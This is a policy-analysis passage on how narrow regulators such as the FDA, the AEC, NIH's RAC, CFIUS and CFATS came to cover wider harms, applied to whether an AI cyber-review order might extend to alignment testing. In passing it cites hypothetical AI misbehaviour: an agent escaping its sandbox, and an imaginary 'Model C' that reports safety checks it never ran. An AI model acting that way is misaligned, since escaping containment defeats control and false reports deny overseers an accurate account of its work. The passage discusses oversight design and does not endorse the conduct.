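The political scientist James Q. Wilson described a contrary tendency in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought that successful agencies develop a strong shared sense of their main task and a "distinctive way of viewing and reacting to the bureaucratic world" (quoted in davekasten's review of the book). Their leaders often care more about autonomy than growth, so they turn down tasks that don't fit. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, long resisted taking on drug cases. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) similarly describes agency executives as guarding their organisation's turf while trying to keep its autonomy. Lee (2019) sees a drawback in this, arguing that an agency which sets priorities by its core mission will pay selective attention to the problems in front of it.

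The NSA and CISA mainly employ people who are good at breaking into computers or keeping others out. Wilson's account suggests that they would readily investigate an agent that escapes its sandbox, since an escape looks like an intrusion, but would probably see false safety reports as somebody else's job. CAISI could behave differently, because it began as the AI Safety Institute, and any staff remaining from that time may see alignment as part of their job. This is one reason to watch which body does the testing as well as what the charter covers.

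An agency can also accept a task and then neglect it. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains this with an economic model in which a principal, such as Congress, gives an agent several goals and can measure progress on some better than on others. If overseers reward an agency for the results they can see, it will put more effort into goals that are easy to measure and less into goals that are hard to measure, especially if the hard-to-measure goals interfere with the others. It will do this even if its staff sincerely want everything that Congress wants and no industry has captured the agency.

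This argument depends heavily on the conflict between goals. Two tasks are complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. For example, a team might have 30 days with a new model and need 25 of them for hacking tests, which produce the score needed to apply the threshold. A proper study of the model's behaviour would take another ten days, so the team can't do both, and its superiors would notice a missing score sooner than a thin study of behaviour. Reading the logs of the hacking tests complements those tests, because it can also reveal whether a low score was genuine. Biber's theory therefore implies that log reading will survive inside a cyber review, while separate tests for deception will suffer even if a new order requires them. Of the five degrees of coverage, alignment could reach guidance, definitions and perhaps a formal duty without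 ever getting much routine testing.

The theory assumes that the measurement problem persists. Agencies can try to solve it by inventing better measures, but Biber thinks old habits and the professional outlook of their staff often stop them. His main case is the Forest Service, the agency Pinchot built, which critics accuse of putting timber ahead of its other goals. A strong sense of purpose may help an agency win new responsibilities and later make it bad at those that don't fit the purpose.

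Biber considers several remedies. Congress can take decisions back, push an agency to develop better measures, or split it up, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It can also set one agency to watch another. The second agency may only be able to comment, as a lobbyist would, or it may be able to block decisions, as the White House budget office can with other agencies' regulations. Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department something close to the lobbyist's role, but only on measuring hacking. The security agencies must consult it on that subject but need not follow its advice.

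Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast traced agencies' narrowness to procedure in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). They argued that politicians can't supervise every decision an agency makes, so they write rules on whom it must consult, what evidence it must consider and who can challenge it. These rules favour the interests that won when the agency was set up. Freeman and Spence describe the rules as control in advance, which politicians supplement with monitoring afterwards. They note that part of this control works by helping interest groups to sue.

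The cyber order fits this account rather well. Security-minded agencies develop the benchmarks, and developers help choose the partners who get early access. Safety researchers have no formal role in the process, and because the framework is voluntary, it creates no duty they could enforce in court. If the theory is right, the review will stay narrow until the procedures change, so an amendment that included alignment researchers would matter more than a speech about alignment. But the theory works best for statutes, which are hard to change, and a later president could rewrite this order as easily as Trump signed it.

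Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's opponents, even when they lose, usually have enough power to demand concessions in its design, which they use to make the agency less effective. The cyber order shows some signs of this in its shortened testing period, lack of new money and licensing clause. Reviewers who struggle to finish their hacking tests in 30 days will have little time for anything else.

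But a weak agency need not stay weak. Mahoney and Thelen cite the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 after a compromise that left it extremely weak, more or less deliberately. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly, until the United States had one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This is probably the most encouraging precedent here for those who hope cyber review will widen. Unlike the commission, though, the cyber review has no law for courts to interpret and no organised groups ready to use one.

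### What the word "security" changes

A charter about security brings its own complications. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), an influential book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School of international relations, argues that calling something a security threat is itself a political act. A leader declares that something endangers the survival of the state, or of something else that people value. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The book calls this process securitisation, and it can happen whether or not the danger is real.

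Securitisation brings attention and powers, but it also changes who handles a problem and how openly. The cyber order changed both by putting the NSA in charge of a classified threshold. The order is milder than the emergency measures securitisation theory describes, because companies can decline to take part. The June 12 letter to Anthropic comes closer, because a single department acted without an interagency review.

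The theory suggests that officials who want action on misaligned models will get it sooner if they describe such models as a threat to national security. An agent that breaks out of its test environment fits that description easily, but a model that quietly fakes its safety checks doesn't, at least until it causes a death. Cases that do fit would go to security agencies, whose findings outsiders may never see. This secrecy is a particular problem for alignment research, because nobody yet has a settled test for deception and outside criticism is one of the main ways to improve the existing tests.

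Powers that begin this way can spread. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article in a debate about privacy after the September 11 attacks, quotes a committee on terrorism law. The committee thought it hardly thinkable that surveillance on such vague grounds could be extended to serious crime in general, so its members evidently saw the temptation to extend it. Securitisation may therefore support the foothold thesis on how much power oversight gains, and the lock-in thesis, which expects oversight to stay narrow, on what it covers. A government could become much more willing to block models and still care only about attacks.

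### Questions to ask of each case

History offers a way to test these theories, provided that one asks the same things of each agency:

1. What triggered the change? It might be a disaster, a scandal or a long campaign. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises Freeman and Spence as finding Congress frozen unless there is a highly visible crisis, so a new statute without one would count against them.
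2. By what legal instrument did it happen? The answer separates drift in practice, conversion, layering and a new statute.
3. How long did it take? Six months without any widening means little if most agencies needed ten years.
4. Who pushed for it? Carpenter would expect to find ambitious officials with a broad coalition, while Moe would look for groups that had gained or lost power.
5. Did it last? A fair minimum is that the new work survived a change of president or a serious attempt to end it.

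The reasons are fairly clear in Pinchot's case. His bureau campaigned for a larger role, gained it through a new act, and then charged fees that went beyond the act. Officials did most of the campaigning, with help from their unusual allies. The transfer came two years after Cannon's attack on the floor of the House, and the Forest Service was still running the national forests a century later, when Biber studied it.

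The Interior Department's Reclamation Service, by contrast, lost much of its early discretion. A 1902 act gave the department more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West, largely as it saw fit. The service wasted the money, and within about a decade Congress had put all its projects under outside review and tight budget control. This case would look like a success if the only test were whether an agency's remit ever widened. The fifth question also covers programmes that end, such as the federal scheme for chemical plant security, which Congress allowed to lapse in 2023.

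A bigger difficulty is that historians mostly write about agencies that expanded. They describe the bureau that took over the forests and the chemist whose twenty-year campaign led to the Food and Drug Administration, but hardly anyone writes about an office that considered a new task and decided against it. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 200 agencies had a real chance to widen their remits and 20 did. If scholars studied 18 of those 20 but only 6 of the other 180, then 75% of the agencies in the studies would have outgrown their charters, compared with 10% of all 200.

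Carpenter partly avoids this problem by comparing the Agriculture Department and the Post Office with the Interior Department, which failed to gain autonomy in the same period. The comparison helps explain the difference, but three departments can't show how often agencies succeed. Freeman and Spence chose environmental and energy law because they know those fields best, which is a good reason but unrelated to whether the fields are typical. Nobody has a list of every agency that could have widened its remit, and it isn't obvious how to make one, since people would disagree about what counts as an opportunity. Past cases can therefore show that agencies sometimes outgrow narrow charters, and under what conditions, but they don't provide a base rate. Anyone who puts a percentage on the chance that cyber review will come to cover alignment failures has to get the number from somewhere else.

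## When did narrowly chartered regulators come to cover wider harms?

Three American bodies that began with narrow technical jobs later took responsibility for harms outside those jobs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started with drug labels, the Atomic Energy Commission with radiation, and a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with microbes that might escape from laboratories. Their histories help show whether the wider oversight depended on the original charter or would have followed from a disaster and a new law anyway.

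### From honest labels to safe drugs

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with adulteration and labelling. According to the FDA's own history, the act's main political support came from the pure food movement, which began among traders. The act let the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, seize adulterated or misbranded products and made manufacturers list eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium, on the label. Nobody had to test a drug before selling it. The American Medical Association had asked for federal drug review but failed to get it.

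*FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* (Junod) describes how little early US drug law covered. In 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels applied to a drug's ingredients and identity but not to claims about what it cured. Congress responded a year later by banning false claims of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud. In the mid-1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a milk sugar and horsetail remedy that some diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The maker produced thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes, but the FDA lost because the court decided that the maker had not intended to defraud anyone.

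By then the agency was trying to replace the act. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* is an insider's account by Cavers, who helped draft the first bill in 1933. Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, started the effort, but most of the drafters were FDA officials and department lawyers, and most of the ideas came from the agency's experience enforcing the old law. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it. Congress took five years to pass it. The drug industry fought it, newspapers that depended on drug advertising mostly ignored it, and President Roosevelt gave it little help. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of harmful products and their labels, which a columnist called the Chamber of Horrors.

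The drafters did not propose that the government license drugs before sale. Cavers thought such a system was politically unworkable and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems it would raise.

In September 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* in The Scientist. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Selling an untested poison was legal, and the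 FDA had the power to seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act eight months later, in June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Ballentine writes that Congress added this requirement to prevent another such tragedy, so the deaths seem to have changed what the law contained as well as when it passed. The new power was fairly weak, because a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 if the agency extended the deadline.

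### Judging whether drugs worked before the law required it

The 1938 act did not require a drug to work. Officials nevertheless considered efficacy when judging the safety of some drugs, a clear case of conversion. A cancer patient who takes a harmless but useless pill in place of real treatment can die, so officials rejected worthless cancer and diabetes products as "unsafe", Junod writes. They also considered efficacy when a drug was so toxic that only its usefulness could justify the risk. In 1961 the health secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, told senators that for diseases such as cancer, safety was "inseparable from consideration of the drug's effectiveness". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted his testimony in a 1979 case about the cancer remedy Laetrile, and noted that both congressional committees had approved of the practice.

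FDA officials treated efficacy as part of safety only in "selected cases", according to the agency's historian, John Swann. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning applied under the 1938 act to sell Lutrexin for premature labour, miscarriage and period pain. The FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support these claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for miscarriage. But it let the application take effect, because the act allowed it to judge only safety. The U.S. Supreme Court described these events in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), and said that 9,457 applications took effect between 1938 and 1962.

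### Thalidomide and a bill about something else

According to Swann's account in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he was worried about prices. A former drug company executive remarked at the hearings that some products didn't work, which attracted more attention than the prices had. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

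Thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, was meanwhile on sale in more than 40 countries. It caused between 8,000 and 10,000 cases of birth defects and an unknown number of stillbirths. The application to sell it in the United States had gone to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA about a month earlier, in September 1960. She sent it back as incomplete within the 60-day limit and kept asking for better evidence while the company complained to her superiors. The United States had about 17 cases. In roughly seven, the parents had brought the drug from abroad, and in the other ten it came from the company's supposed clinical trial, which supplied more than 1,000 doctors.

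Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post in July 1962, while he was struggling to win support for his bill. President Kennedy signed it in October. The law required "substantial evidence" of a new drug's efficacy from well-controlled studies, and silence from the FDA no longer counted as approval.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that thalidomide was a safety disaster and the FDA had been responsible for safety since 1938, yet the main changes in the law that followed concerned efficacy. That is broadly right, though the law also tightened control of clinical trials, which was how most of the affected American families had got the drug. The disaster got the bill passed, but the hearings had already settled much of its content.

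Scholars disagree about how much credit the disasters deserve. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a common "tragedy narrative", in which a shocking event rouses the public and politicians respond with regulation. Daniel Carpenter rejects this narrative in his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*. According to a review in the magazine Asterisk, he argues that the agency and its allies in Congress drove both laws by shaping how the public saw each crisis. In his account, the elixir deaths got limited coverage at first, partly because most victims were African-American men, and Congress acted only after a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. The thalidomide leak fits his theory even better than the elixir case does.

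But the same officials and allies had campaigned for four years before the elixir without getting a law, and Kefauver's bill had stalled before thalidomide. These disasters seem to be the main reason the laws passed when they did, though the campaigners seem to have decided most of what the laws contained. The exception is the 1938 requirement for safety evidence before sale, which the original drafters had not thought they could get.

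The efficacy rule has lasted for more than 60 years. In the Laetrile case, the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make an exception for dying patients, though it later rejected the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco under the same act. From the 1980s on, cancer and AIDS patients won faster access to experimental drugs and looser standards of proof, but companies still have to show that a drug works.

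### Hot water and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, held that the law allowed it to consider only the dangers of radiation. A nuclear plant can also harm a river by drawing in water for cooling and returning it warmer. New Hampshire worried that the planned Vermont Yankee plant would do this to the Connecticut River, and challenged the plant's construction permit. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit agreed that heat was outside the commission's remit, which only Congress could change.

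Congress did so within a year, though not with reactors particularly in mind. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, required all federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. This was layering, because the act added a duty without changing the commission's statute. Davis, in *Taming the Technological Tyger*, treats the act and the court ruling that followed as an expansion of the commission's jurisdiction.

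The commission was reluctant to take on the wider duty and kept it small. It took three months to issue a short policy statement. Under the rules it eventually wrote, nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at a licensing hearing announced before March 4, 1971, some 14 months after the act took effect. The commission justified the delay by warning of a national power crisis. At later hearings, boards could ignore any environmental issue that the parties did not raise, and they could not examine an issue themselves if another agency certified that the plant met that agency's standards.

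Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, sued the Atomic Energy Commission. In the July 1971 ruling, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote that environmental protection was now part of the commission's "basic mandate", and that the commission could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to raise problems. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm. He called its reliance on other agencies' certificates a "total abdication of responsibility". Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as a warning to every federal agency.

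This ruling came only two and a half years after New Hampshire's defeat, with no reactor accident in between. Almost all the people who pushed for the change were outsiders, including a state government, local opponents of a plant, and members of Congress who wanted a general environmental law. The commission's officials cited their narrow charter to refuse responsibility for wider harms. When a new law removed that excuse, they tried to do as little as possible until a court stopped them, much as Wilson's account of agencies and their sense of mission would predict. Of the three histories, this one gives the least reason to hope that cybersecurity officials will take up alignment on their own.

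The wider duty remained after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set environmental conditions on the transmission lines that served a New Hampshire plant. The company argued that the commission had no authority over power lines. The First Circuit, which had ruled against New Hampshire in 1969, decided that the commission had this authority and had to use it in line with the environmental act, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Public Serv. Co. of N.H. v. NRC*.

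The Supreme Court narrowed environmental reviews in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of remote Utah. The Court held that the federal board approving the railway did not have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, because those were separate projects. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a review should go. The original expansion would presumably survive, because warm water from a reactor is a direct effect of the plant that the agency licenses. But *Calvert Cliffs* depended on judges who were willing to look closely at a reluctant agency's excuses, and courts today would be more likely to accept a thin review.

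### The DNA committee that widened without a law

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when scientists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another and were worried about what they might make. The committee wrote guidelines for containing altered organisms in laboratories. NIH made the guidelines a condition of its funding, so they did not bind companies that used only their own money. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recounts that members of Congress proposed bills to turn the guidelines into regulations, extend them to private research and set up a national commission. None of the bills became law.

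In the 1980s the committee nevertheless began reviewing proposals to put altered genes into human patients, a very different subject. A presidential ethics commission had recommended a broader role for it in 1982. NIH made the change by revising its own guidelines, without a disaster or a new statute. The committee came to include ethicists, theologians and patient advocates as well as scientists and physicians, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

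This expansion fits the foothold thesis better than any other here. It was probably easy because NIH had defined the committee's subject by a technique rather than a type of harm. Researchers who moved from bacteria to patients were still using recombinant DNA, so the committee was the obvious body to review their proposals. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had read its charter as covering one harm, radiation, which gave it grounds to decline to consider others. Executive Order 14409 resembles the commission's charter in this respect, while CAISSI's wider remit is somewhat closer to the DNA committee's.

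NIH had given the committee authority by changing its guidelines, and could take that authority away the same way. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) refers to the committee's decades of "waxing and waning authority". In 1997 NIH ended the committee's power to approve or reject gene therapy trials, which left that decision to the FDA. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the committee received stronger oversight powers, as Young reports. By 2014 the field was more mature, and a National Academies committee looking for ways to reduce paperwork concluded that reviewers could use the application that researchers already sent to the FDA.

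In April 2019 NIH stopped the reviews altogether. It also stopped registering gene therapy trials and accepting safety reports on them, and closed its national database of trials (NIH 2019). A renamed committee would advise on emerging technologies in general, a role NIH described as closer to the "original mandate". James Wilson, who had directed the institute that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died, supported the change in an editorial titled "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done".

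NIH had a reasonable case for dropping the committee's public review. Only about 20% of trials had ever gone through it, and the FDA and local boards were also checking patients' safety. Patients therefore kept most of their protection, but the public lost a place to hear experts debate new treatments. When officials had to choose between the FDA's review and the committee's overlapping one, the committee's was easier to drop because it rested on guidelines rather than a statute. Some administration officials have already made a similar argument about CAISSI.

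### What the narrow charters contributed

Drug law widened twice, so the three bodies provide four expansions to compare.

| Expansion | Trigger | Legal instrument | Delay | Main advocates | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths | New statute | 32 years from the 1906 act, 5 from the first bill | FDA officials, Tugwell, Copeland | Yes |
| Drug efficacy, 1962 | Thalidomide | Amending statute, after partial conversion | 24 years | Kefauver and his staff, FDA officials | Yes |
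| Reactors' wider environmental effects, 1970–71 | Pollution disputes, but no reactor accident | Layering by a general statute, then a court ruling | About 2.5 years from the New Hampshire case | A state, local opponents, Congress | Yes, though courts now defer more |
| Human gene therapy, 1980s | A laboratory technique reaching patients | Revised agency guidelines | About 10 years | A presidential commission, NIH | Until 2019 |

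Three of the four expansions needed an act of Congress, and officials later reversed only the fourth. The sample is small, but it counts against a strong foothold thesis, in which a narrow review widens through its own momentum and stays wide.

A weaker version of the claim is better supported, because the FDA's early work made the later laws easier to write and pass. Years of failed prosecutions under the 1906 act taught officials which gaps a new law needed to close. The 1938 act then gave Kelsey the power to hold thalidomide back, and Kefauver's staff used the story of her refusal to rescue his bill. It is harder to say how much difference this made. Britain had no official safety review of new medicines before thalidomide. It set up a voluntary one in 1963 and made efficacy a legal requirement in 1968. If the British case is a fair guide, the disaster would have led to drug review in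 America anyway, and the earlier charter may have brought the efficacy rule forward by about six years.

The FDA's existing records and powers were very useful once the efficacy law had passed. About 4,000 of the drugs it had let through since 1938 were still on the market, and it had an application and a manufacturer to contact for each one. It could also withdraw a drug if the maker failed to supply evidence. Its staff were less well prepared. Junod writes that NIH and the Veterans Administration knew more about running good clinical trials than the FDA did at the time. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the old drugs, and thirty panels of outside experts rated the claims for each. The FDA did not define an adequate study in regulations until 1970, and it was still arguing about the drug Lutrexin before the Supreme Court in 1973, 11 years after the law changed.

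The Atomic Energy Commission had an even more useful form of access, because nobody could build or run a reactor without its permission. This made the environmental act effective, since the commission could not lawfully license a plant until it had weighed the environmental harm. But existing powers have little effect if nobody wants to use them. The FDA could have regulated experimental drugs after 1938 but did not start until 1961.

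The closest parallel for AI is probably the period between 1938 and 1962, when the FDA was officially responsible for judging whether drugs were safe but kept running into questions about whether they worked. Cybersecurity reviewers have a similar reason to study deception, because it can distort a model's hacking scores. The Lutrexin case suggests that reviewers who noticed a model inventing safety checks, as the imaginary Model C did, might tell its developer but would still let it go on sale.

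Thalidomide is a more hopeful precedent, since it led to a law that went well beyond the harm that had shocked people. An AI disaster that involved only hacking could similarly lead Congress to pass a law on deception or unauthorised action by AI systems, but probably only if someone had already written the bill and held the hearings.

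## What happened to oversight that was chartered for security?

Cybersecurity reviewers of AI models guard against hostile people, whereas the early regulators of drugs, reactors and gene splicing dealt mainly with careless or dishonest ones. Programmes that began as defences against spies and terrorists are therefore a closer comparison. Four American programmes have a long enough record to be useful, and they dealt with foreign investment, civilian computers, chemical plants and laboratories that keep dangerous germs. The last two best test whether a security body will take on a danger that has no attacker, because chemicals and germs can also kill people by accident.

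### Foreign buyers, from oil money to a dating app

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, when Americans were worried about investment by oil-exporting countries. For more than a decade it only monitored investment trends and had no power to enforce anything, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

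Congress added enforcement in 1988 by letting the president suspend or prohibit foreign takeovers, largely because Japanese firms were buying American defence companies. It revised the law substantially in 2007 and 2018, as the Treasury explains in *CFIUS Laws and Guidance*. The 2007 revision followed a plan by a firm from the United Arab Emirates to take over commercial operations at six American ports. Concern about Chinese money in advanced technology led to the 2018 revision. Under the Treasury's 2020 rules, the committee also examines certain property deals, investments involving sensitive personal data, and stakes too small to give the investor control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. Jackson (2020), an edition of the same report, mentions the dating app Grindr, which its Chinese owner sold after concerns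 about Americans' personal data.

CFIUS is a good precedent for the part of the foothold thesis that concerns power. Like the AI framework, it began with an executive order and no authority to stop anything, and 13 years later the president could block a deal.

But under every version of the law, the committee has reviewed whether a foreign investor could endanger national security. An American company that handled Grindr's records carelessly would be outside the committee's remit, even if it hurt many users. Cyber reviewers could similarly expand from hacking to biological weapons and then to the theft of model weights without having any reason to examine Model C, the imaginary software tester that reports safety checks it never ran. This doesn't mean that CFIUS turned such work down, since its statute covers only foreign investment. Its history is therefore evidence of little beyond how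 far a security charter can be extended to cover foreign threats.

### The NSA and civilian computers

In 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the privacy group EPIC, says the directive gave the NSA control over all government computer systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, then issued a second directive that extended the NSA's authority to computers outside government. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the 1984 directive in milder terms, saying that it assigned primary responsibility to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. In both accounts, defence officials were given many more computers to protect, but from largely the same spies.

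Congress preferred a civilian agency to be in charge of civilian information. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems that held sensitive information. The NSA was to give technical advice. Only the president could overrule a standard, and he had to notify two congressional committees if he did.

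NIST signed an agreement with the NSA in 1989 that seemed to give much of this authority back. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, examined each clause. A working group of three employees from each agency would review planned security techniques before the public learned of them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of commerce and defence, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody could act on the matter in the meantime, so the NSA could delay a NIST project for months just by disagreeing with it. NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure systems without evaluating the systems itself, and to ask for the NSA's help on all cryptographic matters.

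NIST replied that the review applied only to proposed research in new areas, and that the group had no authority to approve standards. Socolar noted that the agreement did not legally bind the commerce secretary, who could still take firm control. But he was struck by the "extent of influence NSA appears to retain", which the act was supposed to reduce. NIST (1991) wrote in a bulletin for federal agencies that the act and a new classified presidential directive had clarified the division of responsibilities.

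Even where the civilian charter held, it achieved little at first. The act required agencies to write security plans, which NIST and the NSA reviewed. GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) looked at 22 of these plans from ten civilian agencies and found that the process had done little to strengthen security. Agency officials thought the process had only made managers more aware of security. A legal duty to test AI models for deception could likewise produce many plans but little testing.

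The NSA stuck to hostile threats, but Congress still cut its role back within three years because it did not want the military running civilian computer security. This counts against the idea that security agencies can easily expand as long as they stick to such threats. The history also shows how an agency that has formally lost work can regain it through its expertise. If Congress assigned alignment testing to the Commerce Department's centre, CAISSI, but left the secure computers and most of the skilled staff at the NSA, the centre might soon sign a similar agreement with the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA already leads and Commerce advises, which is close to the reverse of the arrangement in the 1987 act.

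### Safer chemicals that officials could not require

A tank of chlorine can poison a town if a terrorist blows it up or if a valve fails. Congress addressed accidents first. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and federal laws on chemical accidents followed in 1986 and 1990, according to an early Congressional Research Service report on chemical security. In 2006 Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security to protect chemical plants from attack. The department's rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), took effect in June 2007.

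The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Chemical Facility Security* explains how CFATS worked. A plant with more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals had to report to the department. Over 36,000 plants did, and officials classed about 3,700 of them as high-risk. Those plants had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan. Officials could reject a plan that did not meet the department's standards, fine a plant that did not comply, and eventually close it. But the law barred officials from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular security measure.

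This restriction mattered most for what engineers call inherently safer technology, which means storing less of a dangerous chemical or replacing it with another. Suppose a plant kept 90 tons of chlorine next to a school. Officials could say that its fence was too weak, but they could not use its failure to switch to something less poisonous as a reason to reject its plan. A switch would have protected the school from both a bomb and a leak, so security and safety overlapped here about as much as they ever do. Early versions of the 2006 law included inherently safer technology, but Congress dropped it after vigorous objections from industry, according to Legal Planet's *Chemical Policy and Homeland Security Redux* (2009).

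Supporters of safer technology argued that a plant with less poison on site would be a less attractive target and would do less damage if attacked. Opponents said reducing the poison was a safety method rather than a security one, that companies' own engineers already did it where it made sense, and that the government lacked the expertise to second-guess them. In a 2011 industry survey, about two-thirds of the respondents that had assessed alternatives called them technically infeasible. Experts also had no agreed way to show that one chemical process was safer than another. AI companies could raise almost all of these objections if a cyber reviewer asked for deception tests, and the objection about measurement would have some merit.

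In 2009 reformers tried again, this time with a bill that described safer chemistry in security terms, as "methods to reduce the consequences of a terrorist attack". It would have required every high-risk plant to assess such methods and allowed the department to require some plants to adopt them. A committee version of the bill, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, authorised $225 million over three years to help pay for the changes. In the floor debate, according to the Congressional Record, one supporter pointed out that Clorox had just announced it would replace chlorine gas at six bleach plants. Charles Dent, a Republican, wanted to add that the changes must not cause any net loss of private jobs while national unemployment was above 4 percent, as it then was, according to LegiList. The House passed the bill that November, but the Senate never did.

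This attempt at securitisation failed, probably because the new wording did not change what the bill would cost chemical companies.

CFATS also had less to do with accidents than its designers expected. In 2007 the department estimated that 62% of regulated plants would be in the programme mainly because chemicals might escape, and 38% because somebody might steal them. By 2012 the actual figures were 13% and 87%.

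On April 17, 2013, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded. Its owner had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about the chemicals there but had never reported to CFATS, although the depot seems to have held enough of them to be covered. In response, Homeland Security compared its records with the EPA's to find other plants that had failed to report. It wrote to more than 3,400 facilities, many of which had already reported. When the U.S. Congress renewed the programme in 2014, the bill kept the ban on rejecting a plan over a particular measure. The accident had helped the programme find more plants to cover but had not extended its purpose beyond security.

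The lock-in thesis fits this case well, except for its claim that narrow oversight crowds out broader oversight. Congress had passed the chemical accident laws at least 16 years before CFATS began, so opponents could reasonably say that another agency was already responsible for safety. Executive Order 14409 names no such agency for alignment. The CFATS threshold also gave plants a small incentive to be safer, since a plant could leave the programme by keeping less of a listed chemical. An AI developer could stay under the cyber threshold by weakening a model's hacking skills, but that would not make the model more honest.

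A narrow charter did not make the programme last, either. Its authority always had an expiry date, which Congress kept extending. In July 2023 a House committee voted unanimously to renew it, according to the Congressional Record (2023). But senators left for summer recess without taking up the House bill, as MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reported, and the authority ended on July 28. CISA, which ran CFATS by then, told plants in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer inspect them or make them follow their own security plans.

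CISA is also one of the agencies that set the AI cyber threshold. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, CISA's active staff for chemical work fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Chemical plants can also no longer have their workers checked against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. In May 2026 CISA was exploring whether another of its legal powers would let it restart those checks. Using that power would be conversion, but only to recover part of CISA's former security work.

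### Vials, locks and live anthrax

The laboratory programme took on more safety work than the other three. After somebody in the United States unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order in the 1990s, Congress told the health department in 1996 to list the most dangerous germs and toxins and control their transfer. The government calls these select agents, and by March 2017 there were 66 of them. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) describes how the programme grew. At first it registered only laboratories that transferred select agents. After the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended it to anyone who possessed or used them, restricted who could have access, and gave the Agriculture Department matching powers over threats to animals and plants.

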